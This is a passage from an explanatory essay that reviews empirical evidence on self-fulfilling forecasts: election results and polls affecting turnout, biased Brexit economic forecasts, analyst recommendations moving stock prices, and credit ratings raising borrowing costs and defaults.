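| Eastern territories | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

The difference-in-differences is 10 points from these rounded figures. Morton and colleagues estimate about 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 19, and conclude that knowing the result had reduced turnout by that much. When they added the mainland and elections from 1981 to 2012, their estimates ranged from 6 to 18 points, depending on how they allowed for trends and population.

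The reform also changed the day of the week, and Saturday may suit more people. To check for other causes, the researchers made the same comparison for parliamentary elections, where mainland results don't reveal who will win a local seat. Turnout rose by 4 points more in the west than in the east, which is not significantly different from zero. But the interval runs from about −6 to 14, so this check can't rule out an 11-point rise from some other cause. A larger comparison that includes the mainland is more reassuring because its estimates are 1 to 3 points and its intervals go no higher than about 9.

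Because the main comparison has only nine territories, unusual events can also change the estimate a lot. In the first round in 2002, the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly qualified for the second. Leaving out that first round reduces the estimate to 9 points, and its interval then just includes zero.

The French estimates also resembled final results more than they resembled ordinary forecasts. Broadcasters got the order of the leading candidates right in all 12 rounds from 1981 to 2012, and most of their figures were within a few tenths of a point. Western voters made up only about 1.5% of the electorate, so by the time they voted they could rarely change the outcome. A poll published a week before an election leaves much more doubt about the result, so it would probably reduce turnout by less.

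Even an 11-point fall in western turnout would have had almost no effect on who became president. In 2007, it would have meant about 91,000 fewer people voting out of the 826,000 registered there, and the winner led by 2.2 million votes in the rest of the country.

### Did western voters follow the winner?

Morton and colleagues also report bandwagon voting, but their evidence for it is much weaker. They estimated how the leading candidate's margin in the western territories varied with that candidate's margin elsewhere in France. Before the reform, each additional point of lead elsewhere was associated with a lead 1.2 points larger in the west. After the reform, it was associated with a lead 4 points smaller. They infer that western voters had followed the winner when they knew who it was.

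The estimate for the period after the reform relies on only four rounds of voting, two in 2007 and two in 2012. The conservative Nicolas Sarkozy won the presidency in 2007, and the socialist François Hollande won by a smaller margin in 2012. If western voters liked Hollande better, the relationship would be negative whatever they knew about the mainland. The earlier estimate is also unstable. It rises from 1.2 to 7.5 when the researchers leave out two lopsided rounds. Even if the bandwagon effect is real, they cannot tell whether people switched to the winner or the winner's supporters became more likely to vote.

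Morton and colleagues describe a more convincing comparison, Marc Meredith and Neil Malhotra's study of California's 2008 presidential primary. The state required some small precincts to vote entirely by post, so more people there voted early. Candidates who had withdrawn before election day did better in those precincts, and the front-runner, Barack Obama, did worse. Late news seems to have moved votes away from candidates who could no longer win, although the news included much more than polls.

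### Close races and turnout

If people stay at home when a race looks settled, a poll showing a close race should raise turnout. *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Swiss referenda. Many Swiss people vote by post in the weeks before a referendum, and the canton of Geneva records how many votes arrive each day, which let the researchers compare turnout just before and just after a national poll came out.

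Turnout in Swiss referendums rose soon after polls showed a close race, relative to referendums where polls showed a wider gap. Turnout in the two groups was similar before the polls appeared, so lasting differences in public interest are unlikely to explain the rise. The effect was largest where newspapers covered the polls most. When Switzerland first introduced these polls, they also had more effect in municipalities whose politics were a poor guide to the national result. That makes sense if polls affect turnout by informing people, because voters in a typical municipality could already learn something about the national result from their neighbours.

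Close polls also raised the underdog's share of the vote, which is the opposite of a bandwagon effect. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that the effects were large enough to reverse important results under plausible conditions.

Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, found that polls showing a closer race had almost no effect on turnout in the United States. During the 2010 elections for state governors, they randomly showed people polls that suggested either a close race or a comfortable lead. The polls changed participants' beliefs about the race, but those who thought it was closer were no more likely to vote. In 2014 they mailed poll results to a much larger group and again found little effect on turnout.

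The results may differ partly because the American experiments measured the effect of reading a poll, while the Swiss study measured the effect of publishing one. When newspapers report a close race, parties may campaign harder and people may urge their friends to vote, so both results could be right.

The American experiments may also have changed beliefs too little to reveal an effect on turnout. Gerber and colleagues warn that the strength of their evidence depends on how much the polls changed people's beliefs. If a postcard changed the beliefs of one recipient in ten, and each of those people became 5 percentage points more likely to vote, average turnout would rise by only half a point. If about half of people vote, an experiment would need roughly 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

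Participants in the American experiments also overestimated the chance of a very close result, whichever poll they saw. If someone reads that a candidate is far ahead but still thinks a few votes might decide the election, they have nearly as much reason to vote as before. French voters who had already heard the result knew that a few votes would not change it.

Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) reached a different result in their field experiment, *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. They criticise earlier experiments that compared a message about closeness with another appeal to vote, because the wording of the appeal may affect turnout. That objection does not apply to Gerber and colleagues, who gave both groups polls. The disagreement is therefore unresolved, but it probably has more to do with what the messages made people believe.

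The form of a forecast may also matter. If a candidate is likely to get 52% of a two-way vote and the typical forecast error is 2 points, her chance of winning is about 84%, which sounds much safer than 52%. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found in *Projecting Confidence* that win probabilities made people more certain of the outcome than vote shares did, and confused many of them. In a game where voting cost money, a high win probability also made participants less likely to vote. A game leaves out duty and social pressure, so the size of that effect may not carry over to real elections. But the result suggests that an experiment using vote shares, as ordinary polls do, could miss an effect of the win probabilities that modern forecasters publish.

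### What a publication ban changes

Many countries restrict polls because lawmakers fear these effects. Morton and colleagues cite a survey of 66 countries from the early 2000s, in which 59 allowed exit polls and 41 of those banned their publication until voting had ended. Thirty of the 66 banned the publication of ordinary polls for between a day and a month before an election.

A ban stops publication, but parties can usually still commission private polls and adjust their campaigns. Voters also remember the last poll they saw. If a candidate led by 10 points a week before the election and the lead has since shrunk to 2, voters under a ban may still act on the 10-point lead. Comparing elections with and without a ban therefore measures the effect of recent polls relative to older ones, not the effect of having polls at all.

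Countries with and without bans also differ in their voting systems, number of parties and whether voting is compulsory. Lago, Guinjoan and Bermúdez (2015), in *Regulating Disinformation*, linked poll embargoes to weaker coordination among voters, who were less likely to abandon candidates with no real chance of winning. This fits the idea that people need recent polls to vote tactically. But a country with many small parties may have more wasted votes anyway, and its parliament may be more inclined to restrict polls because small parties think polls hurt them.

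Comparing elections before and after a change of law within one country avoids most of the differences between countries. France banned the publication of polls for the week before each round of voting from 1977, and cut the ban to two days in 2002. But Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the presidential runoff that year, so a simple comparison with the previous election can't separate the effects of the shorter ban from those of an unusual contest. A better test would compare several places that changed their rules at different times.

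Leaks weaken this kind of design. French media may not publish exit polls before 8 pm, but Belgian and Swiss websites post early estimates while people in France are still voting. If half the voters in a country with a ban see leaked polls, a ban that would otherwise raise turnout by 4 points may appear to raise it by only 2. Leaks also complicate the study of the French reform, because they had become common by 2007. If they reduced turnout on the mainland, comparing against the mainland would exaggerate the reform's effect. The eastern territories are a safer comparison, because most people there had voted before the leaks appeared.

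A leak can be a natural experiment. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* examines the second round that year, when foreign media released exit polls at an unusual time and with unusual confidence. It compares turnout at different hours with the first round and with earlier elections, and finds that turnout fell by about 3 to 4 points after the polls appeared. This effect is smaller than the one in the overseas territories, as expected when many people have already voted and others never see the leak. The comparison assumes that turnout would otherwise have followed its usual pattern through the day, which is uncertain because many left-wing voters had little enthusiasm for a contest between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen.

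### Economic forecasts before the Brexit referendum

Forecasters may also bias their forecasts to influence a vote. Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow (2024), in *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, studied this in the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Banks stood to lose money if Leave won, so they had a reason to forecast worse economic effects from leaving than they expected.

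In the researchers' model, a forecaster weighs the chance of changing the vote against the damage to her reputation if people discover that she lied. If Remain is likely to win, a false forecast about Leave is safer than one about Remain, because after a Remain victory nobody can see what would have happened under Leave. Just before the vote, bookmakers put the chance of a Remain victory at about 85%, so a false forecast about Leave had only about a 15% chance of being tested. Persuading more people to vote Remain would have reduced that chance further.

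Bizzotto and colleagues compared banks and other financial institutions with the rest of the forecasters in a monthly Treasury survey. The two groups made similar forecasts before the government announced the referendum, and similar forecasts of growth if Remain won. But in July 2016, just after Leave won, financial institutions predicted growth for 2017 that was 0.73 percentage points lower than the others predicted (95% interval 0.44 to 1.02). The average forecast that month was about 0.5%, but the economy grew by nearly 2%. The gap between the two groups shrank over the following months and had almost disappeared by the end of the year.

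The weakness is that forecasts made in July could not have influenced a vote held in June. The Treasury survey covered only the most likely outcome, so it contains no individual forecasts for Leave from before the vote, and Bizzotto and colleagues use the July forecasts instead. They argue that a forecaster who had lied would keep up the lie for a while, and point out that the average forecast for Leave in a separate survey was the same in June and July. But the average could have stayed the same while banks became more pessimistic and others more optimistic. The banks in the sample had also lost about 16% of their market value in the two days after the vote, which might have made their forecasters honestly pessimistic.

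Financial institutions that often appeared in the news were more pessimistic than the rest by a further 0.42 points. This is the researchers' best evidence that the forecasts weren't just honest pessimism, because forecasters with a larger audience had more to gain from slanting them. But those institutions may also have been larger or more exposed to the British economy, so this isn't proof. The researchers also found no similar gap between banks and other forecasters after the 2008 financial crisis began or after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which supports their case.

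On May 23, the Treasury predicted that leaving the EU would make the economy 3.6% to 6% smaller within two years than it would otherwise be. The British Election Study was interviewing randomly chosen members of its panel every day, so Bizzotto and colleagues compared people interviewed in the five days before the forecast with those interviewed in the five days after. The share who said they understood the issues rose by 5 points more in the later group, and the share who expected to vote rose by about 4 points more. Interest may have been growing anyway as the referendum approached, and we can't tell from these answers whether the forecast moved anyone towards Remain.

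Errors in politically motivated forecasts are also less useful to researchers than errors in temperature forecasts. If banks published gloomier forecasts whenever their private polls showed Leave gaining ground, the gloomiest forecasts would come before the strongest Leave votes. A researcher might then conclude that the forecasts had backfired, even if they had persuaded thousands of people to vote Remain.

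## Analyst recommendations and stock prices

Analysts at brokerages rate shares on a scale that usually runs from "strong buy" to "sell", so an upgrade is a rough forecast that the shares will do well. Clients who buy after reading it can push the price up and help make the forecast come true. But the price may also rise because the analyst has discovered something good about the company, or because the company published good news that morning and the analyst upgraded the shares in response.

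### How an event study works

The researcher first determines when the recommendation reached investors, then estimates the stock's normal return, usually by fitting a straight line that relates its daily returns over the previous few months to the market's. The intercept, a, is the stock's expected return on a day when the market does not move. The slope, b, is how much the stock tends to move for each 1% move in the market. The estimation period should end several days before the recommendation, so that the recommendation can't affect the estimate.

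She then subtracts the normal return from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Suppose a is 0 and b is 1.2. If the market rises 1% on the day of an upgrade and the stock rises 4.2%, the normal return is 1.2% and the abnormal return is 3.0%.

Some investors react late, so researchers usually add up abnormal returns over a few days. If the market falls 0.5% the next day and the stock falls only 0.1%, that day's abnormal return is 0.5%, and the cumulative abnormal return is 3.5%.

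The last step is to compare the 3.5% move with the stock's moves on ordinary days. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% per day, the standard deviation over two days is 2% × √2, or about 2.8%. A two-day move must exceed 1.96 times that, about 5.5%, to be statistically significant, so 3.5% could easily be chance. An average of 3.5% across 400 similar upgrades would be significant, because the standard error of the average is only about 0.14%. This assumes the 400 upgrades are independent. If most of them came in the same week, the same economic news could have moved all the stocks.

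The normal return serves as the counterfactual, but it accounts only for market-wide movements. The abnormal return therefore still includes the effect of news about the company itself.

### Large averages and rare effects

Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, studied new buy and sell recommendations from major US brokerages. Prices moved sharply at first, even though few recommendations coincided with new public news, and then drifted further in the same direction. The drift after buy recommendations was modest (2.4%) and short-lived. After sell recommendations, prices fell another 9.1% over six months.

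The drift is harder to interpret than the initial reaction. An error of 0.05 percentage points a day in the normal return adds up to more than 6 points over six months. Fama (1998) argued in *Market efficiency, long-term returns, and behavioral finance* that most long-run patterns of this kind tend to disappear with reasonable changes in method. If the drift is real, investors may have been slow to accept the analysts' view, or the analysts may have foreseen bad news that would have arrived anyway.

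Company news also affects the initial price reaction. Loh and Stulz (2010), in *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?*, cite findings that 12–13% of recommendations come in the three days around a quarterly earnings announcement, when only about 5% would if analysts spread them evenly over the year. They used US recommendations from 1994 to 2006 to measure how the average two-day abnormal return after a one-step downgrade changed as they removed days with other news.

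| Downgrades included | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| All | −3.55% |
| None near an earnings announcement | −2.98% |
| Also none near the company's own earnings guidance | −1.91% |
| Also none on days with several recommendations | −1.56% |

More than half of the apparent effect disappears. But the last exclusion may remove too much. If one analyst's downgrade leads others to downgrade the same company that day, excluding the day discards an unusually influential recommendation. Loh and Stulz themselves found that other analysts responded faster to recommendations that moved the price.

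Loh and Stulz then measured how often a single recommendation change visibly moved a stock. They called a change influential if the abnormal return went in the right direction and exceeded 1.96 × √2 times the stock's usual daily volatility (the 5.5% test in the example above). Only 11.7% of changes passed. They compare this with the 5% expected by chance, but half of those chance moves should go in the wrong direction. The fairer benchmark is 2.5% if returns follow the normal curve, and probably somewhat more in practice, because very large price moves are more common than that curve implies.

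About a quarter of analysts never made an influential recommendation change. Influential changes were more likely to come from analysts whom investors had voted the best in their field, those who moved away from the consensus, and those writing about small companies.

Citigroup's shares fell 6.9% on November 1, 2007, when the analyst Meredith Whitney downgraded the bank. Other analysts had downgraded it in the preceding weeks with similar arguments. If her report contained little new information, the fall probably owed something to who wrote it and how many people noticed. But a single day's fall is weak evidence for this, since other worries about banks could have contributed.

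### Did the price move first?

Daily returns cannot show whether a price fell before or after a downgrade on the same day, so Altinkiliç and Hansen (2009), in *On the information role of stock recommendation revisions*, looked at prices within the day. They compared the average price in the first ten minutes of a 40-minute window around each recommendation with the average price in the last ten. Their sample contained more than 44,000 recommendation changes from 1997 to 2003, according to Guerrera and Gangahar (2009), in *Study finds analyst tips don’t move prices*.

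Upgraded shares rose by an average of 0.03% and downgraded shares fell by 0.03%, but most of the movement had come earlier. Altinkiliç and Hansen concluded that analysts "piggyback" on company news, typically downgrading a stock after bad news has lowered its price. According to Tulane University, their companion study of earnings forecasts, written with Vadim Balashov, found a movement of only about 0.04% in a window of the same length.

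These results depend on knowing when each recommendation came out. Suppose a broker publishes a downgrade at 9:45 am, the price falls 2% by 10:00, and a database lists the downgrade's time as noon. A window from 11:40 to 12:20 misses the whole fall, and the analyst appears to have reacted to the fall.

Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Are analysts' recommendations informative?*, found that I/B/E/S, a database that many of these studies use, often listed recommendations as published later than they were. They searched news services for 3,993 changes in recommendations that the database had recorded during trading hours between 2002 and 2007. Of the about 540 they found, 305 had appeared before the recorded time, by an average of 2.4 hours. Correcting the times greatly changed the average 30-minute return.

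| | Around the database's time | Around the news service's time |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | −0.07% | +1.83% |
| Downgrades | −0.09% | −2.10% |

This shows that late time stamps can hide a real reaction. It is less clear that an average recommendation moves a price by 2%. News services carried fewer than one in seven of the recommendations the researchers looked for, and may have favoured those that moved prices. Also, 61% of the recommendations with corrected time stamps came out while the market was closed, so their effect can only be measured from one day's close to the next day's opening. Other news may have come out during those 17½ hours.

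Bradley and colleagues also examined the recommendations they could not find. Overnight returns before these supposedly daytime changes averaged 0.82% for upgrades and −0.84% for downgrades, which the researchers took as a sign that many had come out before the market opened. But piggybacking would produce the same pattern, because good overnight news would raise the opening price and lead an analyst to upgrade the stock later that morning. The returns were only slightly smaller when the researchers excluded days with earnings announcements or guidance, which supports their interpretation but does not rule out piggybacking on other news, such as a lawsuit or a merger.

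Their other evidence is that a quarter of recommendations coincided with a sudden price jump in the same 15-minute interval, even excluding intervals with other company announcements, while jumps occurred in only 0.44% of all intervals. This comparison overstates the link, because the researchers counted each night as one interval and about 41% of jumps happened overnight. Their figures imply that a stock jumped on roughly 4% of nights. Since about 70% of recommendations came out overnight, about 3% of all recommendations would coincide with a jump by chance. A quarter is still far more than that, and the researchers' regressions, which allow for the difference between night and day, also support the link.

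A direct test of piggybacking requires a record of the news. *Do Analyst Stock Recommendations Piggyback on Recent Corporate News?* (2015) used a large database of company news from 2003 to 2010 and found that only 27.9% of recommendation changes went in the same direction as the news before them. This is probably the best evidence against piggybacking as a general explanation, because an analyst who downgrades a company after good news can't simply be repeating that news. Earlier intraday studies had left out changes made after trading hours, but these made up 70% of the total and moved prices more than daytime changes did.

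A price can also move early because someone leaks the recommendation. Heidle and Li, in *Information leakage and opportunistic behavior before analyst recommendations*, studied dealers on the Nasdaq exchange and found signs of leaks in the two to three hours before analysts' reports came out. If leaks are common, a narrow window understates the recommendation's effect, because part of it comes before publication. However, those hours would also look suspicious if the recorded release times were later than the actual ones.

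The later studies make it hard to argue that recommendations barely affect prices. But company news accounts for much of the average reaction in daily data, so the piggybacking argument still matters for the size of the effect. For a typical downgrade, the 1.56% that Loh and Stulz found after removing news days seems a better guide than their initial 3.55% or the 2.10% from the small set of corrected times.

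### Does the move last?

A recommendation can move a stock's price through the information it contains or only through the attention it attracts. Researchers often try to tell these apart by checking whether the move reverses. If people buy a stock only because a newspaper mentions it, the price should fall back once they lose interest. The price should stay higher if the article reveals that the company is worth more than investors thought. Consistent with this, Tetlock found that share prices reverse less after days with public news about the company.

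In *The “Dartboard” Column*, Barber and Loeffler (1993) applied the test to a monthly *Wall Street Journal* column of professionals' stock picks. Over the two days after publication, the picks had an average abnormal return of 4%, and trading volume was about double its normal level. Part of the gain disappeared within 25 trading days. They concluded that naive buying caused some of the rise and information caused the rest.

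The column also printed stocks chosen by throwing darts. *The Performance of Stocks* (Liang, Ramchander and Sharma, 1995) used these as a comparison and found significant abnormal returns for the professionals' picks on the day of publication and the day after. Dart picks are a good way to check whether appearing in the newspaper is enough to raise a stock's price, but they cannot show whether readers who bought the professionals' picks learned anything from them, since readers may buy a stock simply because an expert chose it.

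Reversals are also much harder to measure than initial reactions. If a stock's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% per day, their sum over 25 days has a standard deviation of 10%. A researcher would need almost 200 independent picks to have an 80% chance of detecting a reversal of 2 percentage points. Finding no reversal in a small study is therefore weak evidence that the original move reflected information.

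The window must also be long enough to detect a slow reversal. In *The Information Content of Analysts’ Recommendations Revisited* (2016), Bradley, Clarke and colleagues followed prices for two and a half hours after recommendations that had caused jumps. Upgraded stocks rose a further 0.18% and downgraded ones fell a further 0.44%. On average, then, prices did not reverse within that time, but they could have reversed later, as they did after the Dartboard column.

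### An old story about United Airlines

For most recommendations, nobody knows how much of the content was new. In September 2008, a six-year-old story accidentally circulated as news. Schaper reported for NPR that a reporter at a financial research firm, searching Google for new bankruptcies, found a *Chicago Tribune* article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy on another newspaper's website. The article reached Bloomberg's news service, and investors thought United had gone bankrupt again.

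*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) treated the episode as a natural experiment. Shares in United's parent company fell by as much as 76% within minutes, before the exchange halted trading. They rebounded after United denied the story, but closed 11.2% below the previous day's price. Other airlines' shares fell by 26–32% at their lowest, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, and closed 2.5–5.3% down.

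Since the story contained no news about United's finances in 2008, the fall within those few minutes is close to a pure measure of the effect of a false belief. The slower part of the recovery is more surprising. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* uses a simple pricing model to estimate where the shares would have traded without the story, and finds that after three trading sessions they were still below that estimate by more than the model's margin of error. Marron, in *How Fast Does the Stock Market Forget False News?*, says the effect lasted about seven days.

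A researcher who checked the price after three days might therefore have concluded that the story was partly true. However, the estimate depends on the model, which had to predict an airline's share price during a financial crisis.

### When a lasting move is self-fulfilling

The reversal test has a more basic weakness for research on self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a share trades at $100 and falls to $95 when an analyst downgrades it. The table shows three possible reasons for the fall and, for each, the price a month later with and without the downgrade.

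| Reason for the fall | A month later, with the downgrade | A month later, without it | Influence after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers sell in a brief panic | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| The analyst reveals poor sales that the company will report next week | $95 | $95 | $0 |
| Lenders read the downgrade and charge the company more | $95 | $100 | −$5 |

The test separates the panic from the other two cases, but it cannot show whether the analyst discovered the company's problems or caused them, because the price stays at $95 either way. A researcher who assumes that lasting price moves reflect information would classify a self-fulfilling downgrade as an accurate one.

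The middle row also shows that publication can move a price without a lasting effect, since the downgrade only brings the fall forward by a week. If the company could have hidden its poor sales for years, the price a month later would have been higher without the downgrade, even though the downgrade didn't affect the company's business.

A price reaction is therefore evidence that investors changed their beliefs, but it doesn't show which ones. If investors expect a company to earn $5 per share every year and require a 5% return, they value each share at $100. The price falls to $95 if they lower their earnings forecast to $4.75, but also if they still expect $5 and require a return of about 5.3% because the shares seem riskier.

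The price reaction also does not show that the recommendation changed the company's later earnings. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2010) found that analysts' ratings predicted how earnings would differ from what the market expected, which they attributed to the analysts' information. That explanation is more likely, but a downgrade might also reduce a company's earnings by making it harder to raise money. To measure that effect, a researcher needs to compare the earnings or investment of similar companies whose analyst coverage differed for an unrelated reason, such as the closure of a brokerage.

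## Credit ratings, borrowing costs and default

A credit rating is a published forecast of how likely a borrower is to default, which means failing to pay a debt as promised. Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue most of them. Each step on an agency's scale is called a notch. On S&P's scale, ratings from AAA down to BBB− are investment grade, and those from BB+ down are speculative grade.

Ratings can also have legal force, which stock recommendations do not. Banking rules may require a bank to hold more capital against a loan to a low-rated borrower, and other rules limit the low-rated bonds that insurers and pension funds may own. In 2007, the Cato Institute, a US think tank, complained that regulated institutions had to heed officially recognised agencies' ratings even when the institutions thought those ratings inaccurate. Congress told US regulators in 2010 to remove references to ratings from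 their rules, but private contracts also use ratings. Some include rating triggers, which let lenders charge more or demand early repayment after a downgrade. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5% of companies reported having such triggers.

A downgrade can raise a company's borrowing costs in three ways. It may give lenders new information about the company. It may trigger rules that force some institutions to sell the company's bonds or make the bonds more expensive to hold. It may also lead lenders to pull out because each expects the others to, as in Merton's bank run.

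A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn at its current price. Comparing yields before and after a downgrade mixes the downgrade's effects with those of the company's underlying problems. Suppose a company loses its biggest customer, an agency downgrades it a month later, and its yield rises from 5% to 7% over the two months. The lost customer might account for 1.2 percentage points of the rise, new information from the agency for 0.3, forced selling for 0.4, and lenders' fear of what other lenders will do for 0.1. A researcher sees only the total of 2 points. An event study of the day of the downgrade would leave out most of the 1.2 points, but it would still combine the other three effects.

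Researchers have therefore looked for occasions when a rating changed, or gained legal force, although nothing had happened to the borrower.

### Ratings as opinions

In the earliest case, John Moody published a book in 1909 that graded most listed railroad bonds. *The Value of Ratings* finds that yields rose on bonds he rated lower than their market prices implied, even though public information explained most of his ratings. Regulators did not yet use ratings, so ratings can evidently affect prices even when no regulation depends on them.

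On April 26, 1982, Moody's refined its scale by adding a 1, 2 or 3 to its grades, so a company rated A became A1, A2 or A3. According to *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000), Moody's made the change for all bonds at once, without warning, and with no accompanying change in the companies' risks. Rules that referred only to the letter treated an A1 and an A3 alike, so the price reaction mainly shows the effect of the information in the new ratings.

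Kliger and Sarig compared companies whose new grades were better than expected with those whose grades were worse. Better grades raised the value of a company's debt and lowered the value of its shares, but did not change the value of the whole company. Shareholders can lose when a better grade makes the company's future value seem less uncertain. Suppose a company owes $80 million and is equally likely to be worth $60 million or $140 million next year. Lenders can expect an average of $70 million and shareholders $30 million. If a better grade convinces investors that the two equally likely values are $80 million and $120 million, lenders can expect $80 million and shareholders only $20 million. The company's average value is $100 million in both cases.

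This result counts slightly against a self-fulfilling effect. If investors had thought that a worse grade would itself damage a company, they should have valued the whole company lower. But a small loss of value would be hard to detect among ordinary price movements.

Tang (2009), in *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access*, found that after the refinement, companies that moved up within their letter grade could borrow more cheaply than those that moved down, and that they issued more debt and invested more. But Moody's presumably gave the better grades to companies with better prospects, which might have invested more anyway. Investors already knew something about those prospects, since Tang found that earlier yields partly predicted which companies would move up. The refinement is therefore better evidence that investors learned from ratings than that ratings changed companies'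 investment. Liu, Seyyed and Smith (1999), in *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*, also found a significant change in the yields of bonds that moved down.

### Existing ratings gain legal force

In February 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission certified a fourth rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), for use in its rules on bond investment. The decision is the most direct test of the regulation channel because it changed the legal force of ratings DBRS had already published without changing their content.

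*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) compared companies by how DBRS rated them relative to the agencies that were already certified. After DBRS gained certification, each notch by which its rating was higher than theirs reduced a company's cost of debt by 39 basis points (0.39 percentage points). For a company borrowing $500 million, one notch would save about $2 million a year.

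The estimate assumes that certification did not also make investors take DBRS's opinions more seriously. Kisgen and Strahan's other results give this some support, because the effect came mainly from companies that DBRS rated higher than its rivals did. Under a rule that accepts the better of two ratings, a DBRS rating matters only if it is the higher one. Greater trust in DBRS should also have raised yields for companies it rated lower than its rivals did. However, DBRS may have given high ratings to companies whose finances were about to improve, and whose yields would have fallen in 2003 even without the regulator's decision.

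Private rules can have a similar effect. In 2005, Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indices treated bonds on which the agencies disagreed, which moved some from high-yield to investment grade. Manso cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that these bonds earned positive abnormal returns after the announcement, although no agency had changed its opinion.

### A new scale for towns and states

Until April 2010, Moody's rated US state and local governments on a separate scale, which gave them lower grades than companies with similar credit risk. It then moved them to its global scale. *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* reports that this raised the ratings of more than 18,000 municipal entities, although their credit risk had not changed. Other entities already had ratings in line with the global scale and kept them, so they could serve as a comparison group in a difference-in-differences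 design.

In *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018) found that yields on the upgraded bonds fell relative to yields on bonds that were not upgraded. They concluded that ratings matter to investors apart from any regulatory effect. In *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017) studied how the upgrades affected local economies. Upgraded governments could borrow more, and they spent more. Each extra dollar of spending raised local income by an estimated $1.90, and each additional job cost $20,000 a year.

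Several steps separate a rating change from a change in jobs, and the comparison between upgraded governments and the others has to be valid at each one. Moody's did not choose the upgraded governments at random. If governments with lower ratings were also recovering faster from the recession, the difference in jobs would partly reflect the recovery. Investors may also have bought upgraded bonds with money they would otherwise have lent to governments in the comparison group. If so, the estimates would overstate the total gain, because some of the jobs would have moved from one town to another.

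Researchers also dispute why investors reacted. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* points out that Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002 and had published the conversion formula before applying it. An attentive investor could therefore have worked out most of the new ratings in advance and learned little from their release. The paper argues that investors were responding to the label itself. If so, the price reaction is unusually clean evidence of a rating's influence, since the label was nearly all that changed, though it shows little about the information in ratings.

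Investors may still have learned something from the new scale about how to compare agencies. Benson and Marks (2022), in *The interest cost of split-rated municipal bonds before and after Moody's recalibration*, studied bonds that Moody's and S&P rated differently. Investors had ignored the S&P rating when it was lower, but stopped doing so after the change. The reform therefore changed how investors interpreted other agencies' ratings, as well as raising some of Moody's own.

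### Companies at their country's ceiling

Rating agencies have traditionally avoided rating a company above the government of its home country, a policy known as the sovereign ceiling. If a government's rating falls from A to A−, a company rated A must usually be downgraded too, even if its business is as healthy as before. A company already rated A− can keep its rating.

*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) compares 73 companies that were at or above the ceiling when their governments' ratings fell by a notch or more with companies below the ceiling. The comparison companies were in the same country and year and had similar size, debt, cash flow and earlier investment. Investment by companies at the ceiling fell from 26.6% of their capital to 17.7%, a drop of 8.9 percentage points, compared with a drop of 2.6 points in the comparison group. The simple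 difference is about 6.4 points. An estimate that corrects for imperfect matches is, by coincidence, also 8.9 points. Yields also rose more for the companies at the ceiling.

The agencies' policy caused the extra downgrades, so those downgrades should have contained little news about the companies. The effect could have come from regulation, contracts with rating triggers, or lenders worrying about one another. Almeida and colleagues found stronger effects where a downgrade was more likely to raise banks' capital requirements, which points to regulation, but they caution that 73 companies are too few to divide into groups with much confidence.

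The weakest assumption is that, apart from the downgrade, the government's troubles would have hurt both groups equally. Companies below the ceiling had slightly worse credit, so a crisis should normally hit them harder, which makes the result more convincing. But lenders may have expected the government to rescue the most prominent companies, and a government in trouble is less able to do so. Matching companies on government ownership and dependence on government spending reduces this problem but does not remove it. These downgrades also came mostly during financial crises, when companies could not easily sell shares instead of borrowing, so the effect would probably be smaller in calmer times.

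Adelino and Ferreira (2014) applied the same method to banks. Banks at the ceiling cut their lending and raised their loan rates more than similar banks below it. They also cut lending to borrowers abroad. A recession at home might reduce domestic demand for loans, but it is much less likely to explain why foreign companies borrowed less from these particular banks.

### How a downgrade could cause a default

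Manso's model shows how credit ratings could help cause the defaults they predict. A company's debt carries an interest rate that rises when its rating falls. Its owners keep paying as long as the company is worth more to them that way than in default, so higher interest makes them default sooner. The agency tries to give a rating that matches the true chance of default, but that chance depends on the interest rate, which depends on the rating.

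The numbers below are invented. The last two columns show the company's chance of default within a year if it pays the interest rate that goes with each rating.

| Rating | Chance of default it stands for | Interest rate | Actual chance, normal business | Actual chance, after a bad quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Below 2% | 5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Medium | 2–6% | 8% | 4% | 6.5% |
| Low | Above 6% | 12% | 10% | 13% |

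In normal business, all three ratings would be accurate. If the agency gives the company a high rating, the company pays 5% interest and has a 1% chance of default. With a low rating, the same company pays 12% and has a 10% chance of default.

Suppose the company starts with a high rating and then has a bad quarter. Its chance of default rises to 2.5%, which is too much for a high rating, so the agency downgrades it to medium. The company now pays 8% interest, and its chance of default reaches 6.5%. That is too much for a medium rating, so the agency downgrades it again. At 12% interest, its chance of default is 13%, which fits a low rating, so the downgrades stop. The bad quarter added 1.5 percentage points to the risk, and the two downgrades added another 10.5. An observer who checked the agency's record would find it accurate throughout.

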